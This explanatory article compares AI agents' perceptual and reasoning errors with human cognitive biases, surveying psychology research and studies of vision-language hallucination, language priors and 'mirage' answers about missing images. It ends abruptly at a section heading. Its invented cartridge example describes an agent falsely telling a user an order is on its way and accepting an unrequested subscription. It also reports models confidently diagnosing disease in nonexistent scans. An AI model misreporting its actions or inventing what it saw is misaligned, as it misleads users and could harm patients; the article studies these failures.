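# Reasoning and perceptual errors in AI agents compared with human cognitive biases

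## How an AI agent works, and what counts as a human cognitive bias

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can carry out a task instead of answering a single question. The model reads a description or picture of its situation, decides what to do, acts through software and reads the result. Agents write code, fill in forms, search the web and buy things. They also make mistakes, many of which look like human ones. An agent may overlook something in plain view, draw a conclusion that the facts don't support, or accept whichever option a web page has already ticked.

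Psychologists have studied human mistakes of this sort for more than fifty years and call many of them cognitive biases. AI researchers have borrowed the vocabulary. Whether it fits AI agents depends partly on what an agent does at each step and partly on what a bias is, which psychologists still dispute.

### The agent loop

A language model takes text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This process produces everything a model writes, including plans and commands. A vision-language model works the same way but accepts images as well as text.

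An agent wraps a slower loop around this one:

1. The program puts an observation into the model's context, which is all the text and images the model receives at that step. For an agent that operates a web browser, the observation is often a screenshot.
2. The model writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning about what the observation shows and what to do next.
3. The model writes a tool call, a command in a fixed format such as "click at this position". The program carries it out.
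4. The program adds the result, here a new screenshot, to the context, and the loop starts again.

The full record of observations, reasoning and actions on one task is the agent's trajectory.

The model keeps nothing from one step to the next. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout the task, and the model can use a decision from step three at step nine only if the program puts it back into the context. The program therefore gives the model its own earlier output so that the agent doesn't lose track of the task. As a result, what the model writes next depends on both a screenshot and what the model has already written about it. Some agents drop older screenshots to save room, which leaves the model's description as the only record of what was on the screen. If that description was wrong, there may be nothing left in the context to contradict it.

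### A constructed example

In this invented example, an office manager tells an agent to make a one-time purchase of two black printer cartridges from an online shop that has the office's card and address on file. The agent adds the cartridges to the basket and clicks "Place order". Nothing happens, because the button is greyed out until the box for accepting the shop's terms is ticked. The model looks at the next screenshot and wrongly writes that the button now reads "Order placed". In its chain of thought, it concludes that the order has gone through and that it only has to clear any messages and report back. A panel on the page offers the same cartridges every month, with "Yes" already selected. The agent clicks "Continue", which signs the office up for the monthly subscription, and tells the manager that two cartridges are on their way, although the one-time order was never placed.

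The sentence about the button is a visual hallucination, a statement about an image that the image does not support. The belief that the order went through is reasoning drift, in which a chain of thought or a trajectory moves away from the data and task it began with. The inference would have been sensible if the button had read "Order placed", but the agent relied on its own description of the button and never looked for an order number. Accepting the subscription looks like a default effect, the tendency to keep an option because it was already in place. A preselected "Yes" is a nudge, which changes how the options appear, and may change what people choose, without changing the options themselves.

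These errors are linked, but they do not always occur together. If the agent had read the button correctly, it would not have reached the false conclusion. It might still have signed up for the subscription, since the panel could still have appeared with "Yes" selected. One trajectory also cannot show that the agent tends to choose preselected options. Perhaps it clicked "Continue" by chance and would decline the offer nine times in ten. Testing this would require running the task many times, with "No" preselected in half of the runs.

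### Heuristics and biases

The modern study of such biases in people goes back largely to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they proposed that people assess probabilities and quantities with a small number of heuristics, simple rules that replace a hard calculation with an easier judgement. Their first example is how people judge distance. The more sharply a person sees an object, the closer it seems. This rule has some validity, because in any given scene distant objects look less sharp than near ones. But it also leads to predictable errors, because sharpness depends on visibility as well as distance. People overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air.

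The paper then described three heuristics people use to judge uncertain things. They go by resemblance, go by how easily examples come to mind, or adjust from a starting number, which tends to leave the answer too close to that number (anchoring). Several of the resulting errors persisted when the experimenters paid for correct answers, so wishful thinking did not explain them. Researchers with statistical training avoided the elementary mistakes but made similar ones in less transparent problems. Tversky and Kahneman argued that ordinary experience also does little to correct people, because they don't naturally track how often the things they called 90% likely came true.

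A cognitive bias is a systematic, rather than random, departure of judgement from a stated standard. Whether departures are systematic can be calculated. Most of the arguments have been about which standard to use.

### Bias and random error

Suppose the true value of something is θ, and a judge's estimates X vary from one occasion to the next around a mean m. Then

E[(X − θ)²] = (m − θ)² + E[(X − m)²]

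where E means "the average of". The left side is the mean squared error. On the right stand the square of the bias, which is how far the average estimate lies from the truth, and the variance, which is how much the estimates scatter around their own average. To derive it, write X − θ as (X − m) + (m − θ), square it and take the average. The cross term drops out because X − m averages to zero.

Take two judges who each estimate, four times, the distance to a tower that stands 100 metres away. The numbers are invented.

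| Judge | Estimates (metres) | Mean | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 108, 112, 109, 111 | 110 | 100 | 2.5 | 102.5 |
| B | 80, 120, 90, 110 | 100 | 0 | 250 | 250 |

Averaging many estimates removes judge B's error but does not help judge A, whose average will remain 10 metres too high. Judge A's error on a single estimate is still typically smaller than judge B's.

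The distinction between random and systematic error matters for language models because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. A single wrong answer could be either kind of error. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) lists mistaking random error for systematic error as one way researchers who study people come to see biases that are not there.

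### Can a bias be a good thing?

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist, has been the most persistent critic of the research that Tversky and Kahneman began. One part of his case starts from the arithmetic above. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use a version of the identity for predictions learned from limited data:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise here is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A method's bias is the gap between the true pattern and what the method learns on average, across all the samples of a given size it might have seen.

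They illustrate it with made-up temperature data, 30 noisy observations of a cubic curve. A quadratic is biased because it cannot match the shape of a cubic. A polynomial of degree 10 has no such bias, but it also fits the noise in each sample, so the quadratic predicts better. A person who has seen only a few cases is in a similar position and may do well to ignore some of the information.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the point about judgement with a heuristic called "take-the-best". Someone using it to guess which of two cities is larger goes through the cues in order of how often each one points the right way (one cue might be whether the city has a top-division football team), stops at the first cue that favours one city, and ignores the rest. Averaged over 20 data sets, this rule predicted new cases more accurately than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs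 all the cues together. It used 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression. The advantage depends on the environment, though. In one artificial environment where take-the-best had no bias, it still did worse than a variant that took more information into account. Gigerenzer calls this dependence ecological rationality, meaning that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the environment where someone uses it.

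This argument justifies ignoring information when making predictions, but not obviously giving answers that break a law of probability. For those answers, Gigerenzer argues instead that the researchers chose the wrong law.

### The dispute over norms

The best-known case is the Linda problem. Participants read a description which suggests that a woman called Linda is a feminist. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Under the conjunction rule of probability theory, two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone. In the usual version, about 85% of people break this rule by choosing the second option.

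Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, argued that this is not necessarily a mistake. Some statisticians hold that probability theory concerns repeated events and does not apply to one particular woman. "Probable" in ordinary English can also mean "plausible", and the feminist bank teller is the more plausible character. In the studies he cites, some 20 to 50% of participants also seem to have read "bank teller" as a bank teller who is not active in the movement, in which case their answers involve no violation. When experimenters instead asked how many out of a hundred such people fit each description, the violations fell to 20% or less.

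Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answered that judgements of frequency also show large and systematic biases. Gigerenzer replied that he had never claimed otherwise, and that he wanted models of when and why the errors appear. The two sides may disagree less than their tone suggests. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, a later philosophical analysis, concludes that he does not deny that norms apply to single cases, but objects that the researchers took those norms for granted. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves written in 1974 that a rational judgement must fit the person's other beliefs as well as being internally consistent, and that no simple formal procedure can check this fit.

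Gigerenzer's evidence seems strong enough to make the 85% in the Linda problem a poor measure of bad reasoning, though some people still break the rule when the question is about frequencies. The practical lesson for anyone testing a machine is to state the standard and check that the question cannot reasonably mean something else. The cartridge example is an easy case because nobody would contest the standard. The manager asked for one delivery, so a monthly subscription is wrong.

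### Biases as a good use of limited computation

Another reply to the bias programme accepts the usual standard but asks what it costs to meet it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic h* for a mind as

h* = the h that maximises E[u(result)] − E[cost]

Here u(result) is the value of the judgement or decision that the heuristic leads to, and the cost covers the time and mental resources it uses, which the person could have used for something else. The choice of h* is limited to heuristics that a human brain can run. A person who follows h* will often show a bias, because removing the last of the error would take more time and effort than it is worth. On this account, anchoring can arise when someone stops adjusting a first guess at about the point where further adjustment is no longer worth the effort.

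A good example is probability matching. Suppose one lever pays out 70% of the time and another 30%. Always pulling the better lever wins 70% of the time. People tend to pull it on only about 70% of their turns, which wins 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). In a model that Lieder and Griffiths review, each choice results from a few mental simulations of what might happen. Running one simulation per choice produces exactly this matching, and is the best policy when acting takes at most three times as long as simulating. When more is at stake, the best policy in the model is to run more simulations, and people do move towards always choosing the better option as the money grows.

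This defence differs from Gigerenzer's. If a bias exists to save effort, it should shrink when a person has plenty of time and a good reason to think carefully. But Gigerenzer and Brighton's simple rules can outperform more complex ones even when gathering and processing information takes no effort.

Lieder and Griffiths describe their approach as a method for building models, and think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. In one set of planning experiments that they cite, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and agreed with the optimal strategy about 55% of the time. The method also lets researchers revise their assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes when a prediction fails, so a good fit is stronger evidence if somebody measured that time and effort beforehand.

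### Three levels of resemblance

A machine's error can resemble a human one in its answer, in the conditions that affect it, or in its cause.

Giving the same wrong answer as a person is the weakest of these. For example, a vision-language model and a person might both overestimate the distance to a hill in a hazy photograph. But a wrong distance estimate can only be too high or too low, so agreement on one photograph could easily be luck.

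It is stronger evidence of similarity if the same conditions strengthen and weaken both errors. In the hill example, the model's overestimates would grow as the haze thickened and become underestimates in clear air. In the lever example, a model could match people's answers and still fail this test. If a language model assigned the two levers probabilities of 70% and 30%, and its software picked answers in those proportions, it would reproduce the human split exactly. An experimenter would still have to check whether a larger prize shifted the model's choices, as it shifts people's.

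Even if an AI agent and people make the same error under the same conditions, that does not establish its cause. Lieder and Griffiths point out that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. Naming the error after a human bias does not help much either. Gigerenzer complained that such labels were too loose to explain even human errors. When people neglect background frequencies, researchers call it representativeness (judging by resemblance), and when people rely on those frequencies too heavily, researchers can call it anchoring. Saying that a language model "anchors" describes its answers, but many different internal processes could produce them.

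There is reason to expect biases in language models to have different causes from human ones. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), traces cognitive biases in these models to three sources. First, models learn from human writing, which contains traces of human bias. Second, in the usual architecture each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which favours some orderings of the same information over others, whatever the training text. Third, developers often train models further on the ratings of human judges, who are also biased. None of these sources is a shortage of time or a wish to save effort. Human bias is part of the explanation when a model learns from human writing, but the model can pick up the pattern without going through the process that produced it in people.

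The same test applies to the subscription in the cartridge example. A hurried office manager might well have clicked "Continue" too, which would be the same answer. If preselecting "No" reduced subscriptions among both managers and agents, and stating the monthly price reduced them further for both, the conditions would match as well. The manager may have clicked because reading the panel was a bother, but finding out why the agent clicked would take evidence beyond the click itself, including evidence from inside the model.

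## How a vision-language model misreads an image

In the cartridge example, the model received a screenshot of a greyed-out button and wrote that the button read "Order placed". Mistakes like this can have different causes. The image may lose the detail before it reaches the model, or the network that processes images may fail to encode it. The network that generates text may also produce the expected words even though it received the detail. A sharper screenshot would help only in the first case.

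### From pixels to words

A common design joins two networks that developers first trained separately, a vision encoder and a language model. An image passes through four stages.

1. **Patches.** Software resizes the image and cuts it into a grid of small squares called patches. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears in many of the experiments below, the grid is 24 by 24, which makes 576 patches. In InstructBLIP, another open model that *DAMRO* (2024) compares with it, the grid is 16 by 16. Resizing can make small print illegible.
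2. **Encoding.** The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the patch and its surroundings. Differences that did not matter in the encoder's training may leave little trace in these numbers.
3. **Projection.** A small network, the projection layer, converts the vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The results are image tokens, which join the question in the model's context. Some designs merge neighbouring patches to save computation, which can lose more detail.
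4. **Text generation.** The language model computes each next token from the image tokens, the question and whatever it has already written. It can now add things that were never in the image, because it has also learned which words usually go together.

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) call this design late fusion and point out a weakness in it. The encoder processes the image without taking the question into account, so it produces the same vectors whatever the question is. A person who is asked "do these lines cross?", by contrast, can look again at the place where they might.

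### Image pairs the encoder barely separates

Many open models use the image encoder from CLIP, which was trained to give each image a vector close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Captions rarely mention which way a dog is facing, so this training does little to make the encoder record it.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for images on which CLIP fails in this way. The researchers compared the vectors a and b of two images by their cosine similarity,

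cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They looked for pairs that scored above 0.95 with CLIP but below 0.6 with DINOv2, an encoder whose training used images and no text. To a person, the two images in such a pair look clearly different.

"Eyes Wide Shut?" tested models with 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right, about 150 pairs of images that are visibly different but that the vision encoder CLIP represents as similar. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly.

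The researchers chose the pairs because CLIP confused them, so the scores are a poor guide to how often such errors happen with ordinary pictures. The evidence that the encoder causes the errors is stronger. The researchers sorted the questions into nine types, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to do badly on the same types as CLIP (the correlation was above 0.7 for both). They also retrained LLaVA with a mixture of CLIP and DINOv2 vectors. Raising DINOv2's share to as much as 75% improved the answers about visual details, but made the model worse at following instructions. Larger encoders of the CLIP family helped with only two of the nine types, colour and the state an object is in.

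The language model receives a vector for every patch of an image, and these can preserve a detail that a single summary vector leaves out. Two images with similar summary vectors may therefore still differ in their patch vectors.

### Detail that gets through and still goes unused

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found a case where the detail is not lost. Their test, BlindTest, has seven tasks with simple shapes, such as counting how often two lines cross, deciding whether two circles overlap, and naming the circled letter in a word. Four leading models of 2024 averaged 58.07%, compared with 24% for guessing. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84% overall and 75.36% at counting line crossings, but about 91% on ChartQA, a standard test of questions about charts. The researchers assumed that people would score 100% but did not measure it.

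The models did much better when the shapes were further apart, and some scored close to 100%. Image size made little difference on the line-crossing task, so low resolution does not seem to explain those errors.

To find where the errors arose, the researchers used probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. They probed the image vectors of two small open models before and after the projection layer. The probes were at least 99.47% accurate at telling whether circles overlapped and how many times lines crossed. The encoder and the projection layer had therefore preserved the information needed to answer the questions, but the language model failed to turn it into the right answer.

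I would not extend this result to every visual error, or to the large commercial models, whose internals the researchers could not probe. A probe's task is also easier than the language model's, because the probe is trained for that task alone. Still, the result rules out the simplest explanation, that the encoder never captured the shapes at all.

### Objects that usually occur together

A language model can also add things to an image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied this in the captioning systems of the time. They introduced a measure called CHAIR, which comes in two versions:

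CHAIR_i = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with an invented object / all captions

One system described a woman on a cell phone as "sitting on a bench" when there was no bench. The caption mentions three objects (person, phone, bench), so its CHAIR_i, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, is 1/3. It also counts as one faulty caption in CHAIR_s, the share of captions with at least one such object. Across the systems tested, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained an invented object.

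Another caption described a plate of broccoli with a fork that was not in the image. Rohrbach and colleagues compared the caption with the predictions of two simpler models. The model that used only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while "fork" was the top prediction of the model that used only the preceding words. Systems that invented more objects tended to make more of these word-driven errors. Most systems also invented objects more often when the test images combined objects that had not occurred together in training. For one system, the share of faulty captions rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

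Training the same system to maximise CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption resembles human ones, raised the share from 8.4% to 13.6%, probably because CIDEr penalises invented objects too lightly.

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in newer models. They added random noise to images and looked at which objects the models invented. The models more often invented objects that were common in a standard image collection, and objects that often appear with something actually in the picture, such as a dining table.

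CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object, and its scores depend on the wording of the prompt and the length of the caption. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) therefore introduced POPE, which tests models with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions concern absent objects, which are chosen at random, from the most common objects, or from those that usually accompany what is in the picture. The last group tests directly for co-occurrence errors. A weakness of POPE is that vision-language models tend to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions in general.

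Both tests are still used, but mostly on old models. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026), for example, ran them on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, all from 2023. According to the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), no single measure of faithfulness to the image has become standard. Evidence about newer models comes mainly from tests in which researchers alter a familiar object and check whether the model detects the change.

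### The language prior

The invented fork is an effect of the language prior, what the model would expect to be true from the text alone. Write v for the image, x for the question and y for the text so far. The model computes the probability of each next word w as

p(w | v, x, y)

and the prior is the same quantity without the image, p(w | x, y). (When nobody has supplied an image, the model has only the prior to go on.) Relying on a prior is often sensible. If a photograph is blurred, "yellow" is a good guess for the colour of a banana. But when a banana really is yellow, a correct answer cannot reveal whether the model used the image. The test has to set the two against each other.

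In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models count what is in altered images. They added a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, gave dogs a fifth leg, and removed rows from game boards. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The five models they tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers were the usual number, such as three stripes or four legs. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%. Asking the models to double-check, or to go only by the image, helped very little.

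Again the information seems to have reached the encoder. Probes on the vision encoders of open models could count the legs with 95.26% accuracy.

Removing the background roughly doubled the five models' accuracy, to 38.14%, and cut the share of answers giving the usual number to 35.12%, so familiar surroundings evidently encourage the usual answer. But the share of usual answers fell by about 41 percentage points while accuracy rose by only 21, which means many answers changed from the usual number to another wrong one. The models were also poor at counting, which was harder to see when they mostly gave the usual number.

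People also made mistakes on these images, scoring between about 45% and 96% under a time limit. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images, most of which need only small counts. People chose the right number for 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered ones. These figures come from the majority vote of 25 people per image, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones.

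When the models were wrong about an altered image, 77% of their answers were the usual number. Errors from an inability to count alone would have spread over other numbers too. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the altered ones. The best open model reached 64.6%. Models gave the usual number 64 to 67% of the time when the researchers had removed a part, compared with 22 to 36% when they had added one.

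The main tests ran with reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four open models raised accuracy on altered images by an average of only 3.8 points, and much longer reasoning can make perception worse. Warning the models that some images were digitally altered raised average accuracy across all sixteen by 4.3 points.

In another test of altered images, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's counting accuracy fell from 93.2% on the originals to 15.1% on the altered versions, and 84.5% of its answers followed prior knowledge. But on industrial images, its accuracy was higher for the altered versions (85.1%) than for the originals (72.6%). The effect of altering an image depends heavily on the subject.

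"Language prior" may be too narrow a name for these errors. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced specific names in their questions with general ones, such as "parrot" with "animal", the results hardly changed. Recognising the subject in the image was enough for the models to give the usual count, though they may still have learned from text how many legs a parrot has. Vo and colleagues also built grids in which one cell broke the pattern of its neighbours. Models often reported what would have fit the pattern, though they could not have known from facts about the world what that cell should contain.

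### Subtracting the prior

If a blurred image makes the model lean more on its prior, comparing its output for a clear and a blurred version should reveal what the prior contributes. Leng and colleagues turned this idea into a method called visual contrastive decoding. It works on logits, the scores that the model gives to candidate words before a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. The software runs the model twice, once with the real image v and once with a noisy copy v′, and computes

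new logit(w) = (1 + α) · logit(w | v) − α · logit(w | v′)

where α sets the strength of the correction. Leng and colleagues used α = 1. *CONCOR* (2026) gives the same formula in a form that is easier to read:

new logit(w) = logit(w | v) + α · Δ(w), with Δ(w) = logit(w | v) − logit(w | v′)

A word gains in proportion to how much the real image raised its score.

Leng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a picture of a black banana. As they added noise, the probability of "black" fell and the models favoured the usual colours. Suppose the only candidate words are "yellow" and "black", with these invented logits:

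| Word | Real image | Noisy image | Δ | New logit (α = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yellow | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| black | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

With the real image alone, "yellow" has a probability of e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.5), or about 62%. With the noisy image, its probability rises to 83%. After the subtraction, "black" is more likely, at 65%. The correction changes which word is more likely whenever α times the difference between the two Δs exceeds the original gap of 0.5 between their scores. Here, that happens when α is greater than 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45.

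The formula can also promote implausible words. If the word "purple" has a logit of −3 for the real image and −9 for the noisy one, its new logit is 2 × (−3) + 9 = 3, which is higher than that of "black". To prevent this, the method discards any word whose probability with the real image is less than a fraction β of the leading word's. Leng and colleagues set β to 0.1. The method therefore discards "purple", which has less than 1% of the probability of "yellow".

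They reported gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE (in F1, a score lowered by both missed objects and falsely reported ones). It is unclear how much of the gain came from the subtraction, because their method also removed unlikely words, which could prevent some errors by itself. Their baseline picked words at random according to the model's probabilities, unlikely ones included. A later critique, *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), disputes that contrastive decoding reduces object hallucination at all.

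The method also has drawbacks. It needs two runs of the model for every word, as *First Logit Boosting* (2026) points out, and *ClearSight* (2025) adds that subtracting the prior can make the text less coherent, since the prior also contains ordinary knowledge of language. Subtraction also can't restore a detail that the encoder never recorded. If a black banana and a yellow one had the same vectors, Δ would contain nothing about the colour.

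### The image's influence fades as the text grows

Contrastive decoding also becomes less effective in long answers, because it relies on the difference between a model's probabilities with and without the image. *CRoPS* (2026) measured this difference and found that it became much smaller as the answer went on.

One reason a vision-language model misreads an image could be that text competes with the image for attention. For each new token, the language model takes weighted averages of information from the tokens before it, with weights that add up to 1. If every token had equal weight, 576 image tokens would get 97% of the total with 20 text tokens present, but only 49% with 600. Real weights are far from equal, so this is only an illustration. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Summary-Guided Decoding* (2024) reports that attention to the image dropped as the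 text grew, and that invented objects became more frequent.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) reports that the image contributed much less to hallucinated tokens (words or parts of words) than to truthful ones.

A correlation between text length and invented details can have explanations other than that models stop using the image. A caption usually begins with the obvious objects and leaves the doubtful ones for the end. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024) also notes that a smaller influence from the image is harmless if the text already contains everything relevant from it.

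Removing image information on purpose gives more direct evidence. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes deleting the image tokens partway through the layers of Qwen3-VL, a recent open model. The model was tested on HallusionBench, which uses groups of related questions to separate answers based on the image from answers based on the prior. Deleting the tokens at very early layers lowered its score from 74.55 to 68.03 and made its answers longer. The drop is modest, perhaps because the model had already copied much of the visual information into its other tokens.

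The text that accumulates in an agent's context includes its own reports of earlier screenshots. Taking a new screenshot or cropping the old one puts fresh image tokens near the end of the context, but the model may not use them well.

### Pictures made during reasoning

Some systems let a model mark up an image while it reasons, for example by drawing a line on a geometry problem or highlighting an object. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the marked-up images affect the answer. They collected 1,200 problems of 12 kinds, from geometry to everyday scenes. To exclude problems that need no image, they gave a model a detailed written description in place of each image and dropped every problem it solved in at least three of five attempts.

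Each model then worked under four conditions. In the first, it reasoned in text only. In the second, it wrote drawing instructions that nobody carried out. In the third, it wrote instructions and received the edited picture from a separate drawing program. In the fourth, it received a corrupted picture that looked natural but had an error that mattered to the problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

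| Model | Text only | Instructions only | Edited picture | Corrupted picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Edited pictures helped only o3, by 0.3 points over text alone, while GPT-5.5 lost 5.6 points. But the models did not ignore the pictures. Corrupting them changed 32.7 to 54.2% of answers, depending on the model. Some of those answers would have changed anyway, since two runs under the same condition can differ, but accuracy on problems about 3D scenes also fell, by between 5 points (GPT-5.5) and 19.5 points (o3).

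Part of the problem was the drawing. Yan and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, rate the most important step of each attempt from 0 to 1. The instructions scored at least 0.96 on average for having a relevant goal, but the pictures scored only 0.59 to 0.63 for following them correctly. Two people who checked a sample of these ratings found more than 90% at least partly reasonable.

Better drawing might not help much, though. Yan and colleagues compared the edited-picture condition with the instructions-only one by counting the problems solved in only one of them. Even when the picture had the top rating, the net effect of using it was −1.2 points for 2D problems, +0.3 for 3D scenes and +0.9 for everyday scenes. An accurate highlight adds no new facts about the scene, and the edited picture goes through the same encoder and language model as the original.

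## Answers about images that were never supplied

Vision-language models also answer questions about images that nobody attached. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call such an answer a mirage and distinguish it from a hallucination, in which the model adds or changes details in an image that exists. In a mirage, the model describes a nonexistent image without expressing doubt and bases the rest of its answer on that description. This is a little like Anton syndrome, in which people who are blind insist that they can see.

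A model that answers as if it had seen a missing image can still be right. If someone forgets to attach a photograph of a banana and asks what colour the banana is, "yellow" will usually be correct. An agent could face the same situation when a screenshot fails to load or its program drops the image from the context.

### The Phantom-0 test

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0 to measure how often models do this. It contains 200 questions that each refer to an image, with ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. The researchers sent all the questions without images. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither.

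The leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%. Their answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked which celestial object an image showed, GPT-4.1 described Saturn, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon.

The researchers then told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common kind of instruction in tests of these models. Most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The instruction implies that an image is there, although it could also have prompted the models to notice that there was no visual evidence. The companies' chat apps produced fewer mirages than the models did when accessed directly, until the researchers added the line "Number of attachments: 1".

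Phantom-0 is evidence about the models themselves, because they had to invent every visual detail in their answers, but the exact rates are less certain. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar automated judge with human ratings. The judge detected 96% of the answers that people rated as mirages, but people agreed with only 48% of its mirage labels. Many of the test cases had a wrong image instead of no image, and a judge that reads only the text cannot detect when an answer correctly describes the wrong image. Phantom-0 has no such cases, so its rates are probably less inflated.

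### Invented images that show disease

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that did not exist. They ran the test 200 times for each of five kinds of image: skin moles, heart traces, brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue slides. In every message, they told the model that there was one attachment. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

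Whether the model's tendency to diagnose disease is a bias depends on what it is compared with. People seldom ask for a diagnosis of a mole that looks healthy, so disease might be a reasonable guess about what a missing picture would show. The experiment did not compare the invented diagnoses with diagnoses of real images that patients send. The model was clearly wrong to claim it had seen the disease, and that claim could send a patient whose upload failed to a surgeon.

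### The mirage score

If models can answer without an image, a high score on a test of vision may not reflect vision. Asadi and colleagues therefore ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images, and defined

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

On MicroVQA, a benchmark of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions correctly without the images, which is 43.8%. With the images it scored 61.5%. Its mirage score is therefore 43.8/61.5, or about 71%. The same calculation for two other models gives:

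| Model | Without images | With images | Added by images | Mirage score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 17.7 points | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 18.6 points | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 36.7 points | 47% |

Asadi and colleagues report that the models' average scores were between 70% and 80%, and that for every model and benchmark, images added less accuracy than the model had without them. Their counts don't fit the second claim for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, as the table shows, or on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, where its accuracy was 37.9% without images and images added 39.9 points. The counts may come from a separate run. On all three benchmarks with published counts, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest accuracy of the three models without images and the highest with them, which suggests that it made more use of the images.

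The mirage score mainly measures how much of a benchmark a model can answer from the text, but lucky guesses also contribute. With five options, random guessing gets 20% right, which alone would give GPT-5.1 a mirage score of 33% on MicroVQA. On a yes-or-no benchmark, coin flips would give a model that scores 70% with images a mirage score of 71%. The prompts for multiple-choice questions also required the models to select exactly one answer, so the results can't show whether a model would have declined if allowed to. A high mirage score also doesn't show that a model ignores images when it has them, just as a student who could answer half of a reading test from general knowledge may still read the passage. Asadi and colleagues say they are not claiming that models never use images.

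They proposed cleaning the benchmarks by removing every question that any of the models being compared answered correctly without the image. With three models, this left only 23 to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But the procedure would shrink even a perfect benchmark, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. The procedure also tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. The researchers recommend using the cleaned benchmarks only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

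### A text-only model that beat radiologists

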